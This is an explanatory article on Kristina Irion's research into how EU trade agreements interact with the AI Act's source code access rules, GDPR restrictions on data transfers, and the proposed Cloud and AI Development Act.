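The Commission adopted these rules after agreeing to the clause with Singapore, Korea and India, which suggests that trade commitments probably hadn't made it reluctant to demand code in general. But the leading developers of general-purpose models are American and Chinese, and the EU has no trade agreement containing the clause with either country, so their governments couldn't use the clause to challenge an evaluation.

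### Which foreign companies must comply

The AI Act applies to providers, the companies that put AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces Article 2, which covers providers whether they are "established or located within the Union or in a third country". The European Commission's *Harmonised rules on Artificial Intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)* (2021) also covered providers and users outside the EU if their system's output was used inside it. The adopted Act keeps this rule for providers and deployers, its term for organisations that use AI systems in their work.

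Suppose a lender in Amsterdam sends its loan applications to a company in Toronto. The company runs its scoring system in Canada and sends back only the scores. It has no office in the EU and has never sold its software there, but the Act applies to it because the lender uses the scores in Amsterdam. The Act does not apply when the same company scores Canadian applicants for a Canadian bank and nobody uses the results in the EU.

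Irion's 2021 study dealt with the trade side of such cases, which in her view the GATS already covers. She thought the source code clause might conflict with some EU plans, including the proposal in the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI for certified testing centres to check high-risk systems before their sale. When the EU applies its rules to foreign suppliers, their governments can invoke the trade agreements they have signed with it. Exempting those suppliers would avoid such conflicts but leave EU consumers unprotected.

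### Do other countries follow EU rules?

The Act could also influence companies and governments that it doesn't bind. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two, and governments may copy the rules into their own laws. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it wrote that the proposal strengthened the EU's role in shaping "global norms and standards". South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems, much as the EU does with high-risk ones. By contrast, Japan's 2025 law has no penalties and mainly promotes the technology.

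Trade agreements can make it harder for other countries to copy the AI Act. A CPTPP member that adopted the Act's rule on source code could face a complaint from another member, and the exceptions in the CPTPP's source code clause would not help it. India is in a better position because its agreement with the EU permits examinations of source code. The source code clause, which the EU itself continues to promote, may therefore affect which countries can follow the EU's example.

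Some Europeans doubt that other countries should copy the EU's digital rules. Berggren writes that some of these rules have hampered the digital economy with burdensome requirements, and wants the EU to review them and negotiate more flexibly with its trade partners. EDRi denies wanting to impose the EU's rulebook on others and says every country should keep the ability to regulate in the public interest.

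The European Parliament has begun to consider AI and trade together, an approach Irion found missing from the Commission's trade policy in 2021. On 20 May 2026 it adopted a resolution by 527 votes to 62, with 59 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on Commission to assess impact of trade agreements*. The Parliament asked the Commission to study, before concluding trade agreements, which sectors AI is likely to affect and how its use would affect workers' rights and the environment.

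### American pressure on EU digital rules

The United States has also used tariffs to press the EU over its digital rules. Trump administration officials made clear they would not lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of those rules, according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, replied that Europeans had adopted their rules democratically and would protect their "tech sovereignty".

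Irion discussed the dispute in December 2025 on a podcast by Rethink Trade, an American advocacy group. Her institute's announcement, *Podcast with Kristina Irion* (IViR, 2025), described the administration as "blackmailing Europe" over the tariffs to make it tone down its digital rulebook. This problem is far from the one she analysed in 2021, because a government that threatens tariffs doesn't need a source code clause, and the general exceptions are no defence against it.

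It is hard to tell how much the pressure has achieved. The EU amended the AI Act in 2026, but European companies and trade advisers had also been asking for simpler rules. The amended Act still lets authorities demand source code. The Commission also adopted its rules on access to general-purpose models after the tariff threats had begun, although most of the leading models are American.

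## What does Irion say about privacy, data flows and "European values" in trade deals?

Irion began studying the conflict between trade agreements and privacy law before she turned to source code. Since 2016 she has written much of this work with Svetlana Yakovleva, a researcher at IViR who also practises law in Amsterdam. EU law protects personal data as a fundamental right and restricts sending such data abroad, but trade law treats that restriction as a barrier to services, which the EU has to justify if another country complains.

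The restriction is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. A company may freely send personal data to a country outside the European Economic Area if the European Commission has found that the country protects it adequately. For other countries, the company needs another safeguard, usually standard contractual clauses, in which the recipient promises to protect the data. Without these rules, companies could escape EU privacy law by moving data to a country with weak protection.

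### The GATS test applied to an adequacy decision

Suppose a lender in Amsterdam can hire a credit-scoring company in Toronto or an equally good one in Bangalore. Canada has an adequacy decision for commercial organisations and India has none, so hiring the Indian company means extra legal work. If the lender chooses the Canadian company for that reason, India could complain at the WTO.

Irion, Yakovleva and Bartl examined this kind of complaint in *Trade and Privacy* (2016). Four consumer and digital rights groups, including EDRi, commissioned the study while the EU was negotiating new agreements on services. No WTO tribunal had ruled on a data protection law, so Irion and her co-authors had to rely on cases about other subjects, such as bananas and online gambling.

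India would start with most-favoured-nation treatment, the duty to treat services from one WTO member no less favourably than "like" services from another. Services are alike if they compete. The EU could reply that customers care so much about privacy that a service from a country with strong protection is a different product. According to the study, this argument has some chance for services sold to businesses, which often ask for their data to stay in Europe, but less for consumer services, because people say they value privacy and then act otherwise. The EU could not rely on its good intentions at this stage, since WTO tribunals look only at the effect on competition. It would probably need the general exceptions.

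To invoke the exception for privacy laws, the EU would have to choose which law its restriction on data transfers helps to enforce. If it named the transfer rules, it would be using the disputed rules to justify themselves. Irion and her co-authors advise naming parts of data protection law that treat all companies alike, such as people's right to see their data.

Yakovleva and Irion find the greatest legal risk in the next two steps. To decide whether the restriction is necessary, the tribunal would weigh how much it contributes to enforcing EU law, not to privacy itself, so weak enforcement in practice would count against the EU. India could also propose a less restrictive alternative. In *Toward Compatibility of the EU Trade Policy with the General Data Protection Regulation* (2020), they mention the mechanisms used in Canada and some Asia-Pacific countries as examples.

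The last step is to check whether the EU applies its rule consistently. The Commission had accepted a special scheme for American companies, Safe Harbour, while other countries without an adequacy decision had nothing similar, which India could call arbitrary. In the gambling case, the United States failed at this step because one of its laws seemed to let domestic firms take remote bets on horse races. The EU can reduce this risk without changing trade law, and the 2016 study recommended that the Commission adopt procedural rules for treating countries alike.

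Other scholars are more confident that the EU would win. *Personal Data Transfer* also finds possible breaches of the GATS, but concludes that the exceptions can justify them because EU law recognises privacy and data protection as fundamental rights. Irion and her co-authors had pointed out that the EU court's interpretations do not bind WTO tribunals, so a right's status in EU law does not settle whether a trade restriction is necessary. But they didn't predict that the EU would lose. They also treated Public Citizen's count of failed exceptions more cautiously than Irion did in 2021, noting that some of the losing measures had looked protectionist.

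If the EU lost, its privacy law would remain in force, because WTO rulings do not automatically change EU law. India could seek permission to retaliate, though, and the EU might be unable to loosen its rules in response. Although the restriction on data must be necessary under trade law, the Charter of Fundamental Rights allows the EU to limit data protection only where this is strictly necessary. The Court of Justice of the EU struck down Safe Harbour in its 2015 *Schrems* judgment and the replacement, Privacy Shield, in 2020.

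### The 2018 model clauses

The 2016 study recommended that new trade agreements fully exempt present and future EU data protection law, without requiring that law to be consistent with the rest of the agreement. The European Parliament had already called for this. The study also recommended that, until the EU obtained this exemption, it make no new promises on free data flows that did not refer to each country's privacy laws. It further recommended that the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, give an opinion on draft agreements.

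In 2018 the Commission adopted model clauses for its trade negotiations that largely achieved this. One clause bans specific restrictions, such as requiring companies to store data locally or use local computing facilities. Another recognises data protection and privacy as fundamental rights and lets each government adopt the safeguards "it deems appropriate", including rules on transfers. Under these clauses, the EU would not have to prove to a tribunal that its treatment of the Bangalore company was necessary.

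Yakovleva and Irion compare the second clause to the national security exception in the GATS, which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary". They support the clause because they think the EU, not trade tribunals, should decide how to protect fundamental rights. The clause may give the EU less discretion than this comparison suggests. In the 2019 case they cite, about Russian restrictions on transit, the tribunal still examined whether there was an international emergency. A tribunal could similarly examine whether a supposed privacy rule was related to privacy.

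Members of the European Parliament disagreed about the clauses. CPO Magazine reports that Viviane Reding, a former EU justice commissioner, called them "a silver bullet", while Marietje Schaake called them "a fraught compromise". In *Pitching trade against privacy* (2020), Yakovleva and Irion placed the clauses in the EU's longer history of promoting data flows abroad while restricting them at home, and described earlier attempts to align the two policies as "riddled with contradictions". By then the EU had proposed the clauses at the WTO and to Australia, Chile, Indonesia, New Zealand and Tunisia.

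A privacy exemption also has limits if an agreement protects foreign investors. Investment chapters can let a company bring a claim without waiting for its government. FFII's *Broken data protection in EU trade agreements*, a campaign group's note that builds on the 2016 study, says these claims add conditions to the exemption and create risks that governments can't control. Irion and her co-authors were less alarmed, because an investor could win only money and not the removal of the law.

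### The EU-UK agreement

The EU-UK Trade and Cooperation Agreement changed the model. It bans the same kinds of data localisation, but Article 202 recognises only that individuals have "a right" to data protection and privacy, not a fundamental one. More importantly, the agreement no longer lets each side adopt whatever safeguards it deems appropriate. A government may restrict transfers to protect privacy only if its law also provides ways to transfer data "under conditions of general application". A footnote defines these as objective conditions that apply to an unspecified number of businesses.

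The GDPR should pass this test because companies can use standard contractual clauses when there is no adequacy decision. A law that allowed transfers only after a minister personally approved each company might fail. The EU-UK wording therefore gives a tribunal a condition to check, which the model clause tried to avoid, but the tribunal would not have to decide whether the privacy rule was the least restrictive one available.

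In *§ 16 Digital Trade*, a commentary on the digital trade chapter of the EU-UK trade agreement, Irion and Burri (2024) say that balancing data flows and privacy was one of the main issues in the negotiations. They call the result a new modification of EU trade strategy that could have important consequences for both sides. The EU gave up some freedom to restrict data flows, and in return it gained some protection against the UK using privacy as a pretext to restrict them.

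### The case for binding rules on data flows

Supporters of binding rules fear that governments will favour local companies by requiring data to stay in the country and calling this a privacy measure. The broader the privacy exception, the harder it is for other countries to object. In a passage of *Pitching trade against privacy* that Scholte quotes, Yakovleva and Irion acknowledged that a blanket exception might shelter "otherwise unjustifiable IT and data localization requirements".

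The economist Hosuk Lee-Makiyama made the commercial case in *Why Data Flows Matter*, an interview on the industry-run blog Project DisCo. Lee-Makiyama argued that the EU defines personal data so broadly that the term covers nearly everything companies transmit. Lee-Makiyama added that if courts blocked every legal way to send such data to the United States, they would in effect impose an embargo on data processors outside the EU, which would cost the EU at least 0.4% of GDP.

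The estimate is of what a complete stop might cost, which is an extreme case. After the court struck down Safe Harbour in 2015, regulators gave companies time to adapt and directed them to other legal grounds for transfers. The 2016 study found that neither the EU nor any member state had fully suspended transfers to the United States. A trade agreement would also be a poor remedy for such a ruling, because the Charter ranks above the EU's trade agreements and the court could still block transfers that violated the Charter.

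Yakovleva's own *Privacy Protection(ism)* (2020) gives the fullest reply to the charge of protectionism. It argues that governments should stop debating what "protectionism" means and ask how far trade rules may interfere with a society's values. In a Jotwell review, the American privacy scholar Margot Kaminski explains that the article distinguishes two views of personal data. If data is an economic asset, privacy law exists to make trade possible, and a rule that goes further looks protectionist. But if privacy law protects human rights, the fact that it restricts trade is not enough to show that it goes too far. This argument is persuasive about the GDPR, which binds European and foreign companies alike. However, it offers no way to recognise a government that only pretends to care about privacy, a problem the EU-UK condition deals with better.

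### Should privacy have its own trade treaty?

Chander and Schwartz (2023), in *Privacy and/or Trade*, found that more than sixty countries outside the EU now assess whether other countries' privacy laws are adequate. These countries apply the test unevenly, which favours the largest companies because they can best afford to comply with so many different rules. The scoring company in Bangalore might have to satisfy dozens of governments. Chander and Schwartz propose a global privacy agreement, with standards written by privacy experts and enforced through the trade system.

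*Privacy Peg, Trade Hole* (2023), a response to which Irion, Kaminski and Yakovleva contributed equally, argues in its subtitle that "we (still) shouldn't put data privacy in trade law". Irion's earlier work supports this position by arguing that a trade tribunal might still judge national privacy laws by their effect on trade, even if privacy experts wrote the standards. The objection doesn't solve the problem of sixty different adequacy tests, and smaller companies would continue to bear much of the cost.

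Irion recommended a full exemption in 2016, supported the EU's model clauses in 2020, and then opposed using trade law for a global privacy agreement. Throughout, she and her co-authors have tried to keep decisions about privacy away from trade tribunals. Writing alone in *Governing cross-border data flows*, Yakovleva (2024) goes further and proposes reforming both trade law and the GDPR's rules on transfers. In 2020 she and Irion had conceded only that "some might argue" those rules were too formalistic.

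### Human rights and "European values"

Irion's chapter *Panta Rhei* (2021), named after the Greek saying that everything flows, criticises the idea of "data flows", a metaphor that trade lawyers have turned into a policy concept. Companies decide to send data abroad, as a lender does with applicants' files, but the metaphor makes data sound like water, which moves by itself until someone builds a dam. Irion argues that human rights still depend mostly on national institutions, and that cross-border digital business weakens these institutions faster than countries build international ones to replace them. She doubts that trade rules on data will improve respect for human rights, and wants trade law to recognise those rights.

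This can be reconciled with her later view that data privacy doesn't belong in trade law, provided that trade law recognises human rights as a limit on its reach and leaves the content of privacy law to other institutions. The 2018 model clauses work in roughly this way.

The same year, Irion, Ans Kolk, Mira Burri and Stefania Milan wrote *Governing "European values" inside data flows*, an editorial introducing a special issue of Internet Policy Review. They define European values as the fundamental rights and important public interests on which European societies rest. They consider these hard to protect in a global digital economy, partly because the United States and China lead in new technologies. They call for research from several disciplines into which values can still work when data crosses borders.

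### Digital sovereignty and the Cloud and AI Development Act

Digital sovereignty, the aim of keeping control over the technology and data a state depends on, has since become a larger part of Irion's work. In 2020 she and Yakovleva mentioned it among the interests that would come up at the WTO as China, Russia and developing countries joined the talks on data flows. They were concerned then with the EU's freedom to make its own privacy rules, but by 2026 Irion was also asking who owns and controls the computers.

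The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026 to increase Europe's computing capacity and reduce its dependence on foreign providers. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) quotes a Commission definition of digital sovereignty as strategic independence "while remaining open and connected to global networks". In a July 2025 response to the public consultation, Irion wrote mainly about the environmental sustainability of data centres and the case for digital infrastructure that serves public values.

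IViR dates its position paper on the proposal, subtitled "not the industrial policy the EU needs", to 6 November 2026. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Irion, Anushka Mittal, Laurens Naudts and Charis Papaevangelou wrote it. According to the University of Amsterdam's *EU plan for cloud and AI falls short on digital autonomy* (2026), three American companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market. Irion and her co-authors argue that building more data centres won't change this if foreign providers can run them. They also question why data centres should have priority for land, water and electricity, and want local communities to have more say.

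Their main legal objection concerns public procurement. The proposal sorts public services by risk into four assurance levels, with stricter requirements for cloud providers at each level. The Commission expects only 10% of uses to need the highest levels, which exclude providers from outside the EU. If a Dutch city's parking permits fall into the lowest level, for example, the city may be unable to require a European cloud provider for them. Irion says the proposal "could even prevent public sector organisations from consciously choosing a European alternative".

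She developed this point with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future in a separate report, *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Warso and Irion, 2026). They estimate that about 70% of public sector activities would fall into the lowest level, because the higher ones are reserved for activities that contribute to "the preservation of public order". They say the proposal therefore risks capping sovereignty requirements when it should set a minimum. The second level would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements involving large American companies. Warso and Irion want to remove the public order threshold or define it broadly, and to prohibit providers from training AI on a public body's data without its permission. They would also give oversight to an independent board, partly because the Commission is exposed to geopolitical pressure.

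The industry association CCIA Europe (2026) thinks the proposal gives national authorities too much freedom to prefer European providers, whereas Warso and Irion think it gives them too little. The association calls the proposal a recipe for discrimination "in 27 different ways", because each member state could shut out trusted foreign suppliers. It also fears that the rules could extend to banks and energy companies.

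Irion's own work on trade law suggests a problem with removing the threshold. The WTO's Government Procurement Agreement, which binds both the EU and the United States, has an exception for measures necessary to protect public order. The threshold may make it easier for the EU to use this exception to defend excluding American providers. If a Dutch city could also exclude them from its parking-permit system, the EU would find it harder to show that public order required the exclusion.

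The 2021 editorial asked how European values could survive in a digital economy led by others. The position paper extends this concern from rights to infrastructure and calls for Europe to depend less on those others, but it does not treat European ownership as enough. Irion says digital autonomy also requires sustainability rules, democratic participation and support for open alternatives, so a European company that built data centres without regard for local people would not meet her standard.
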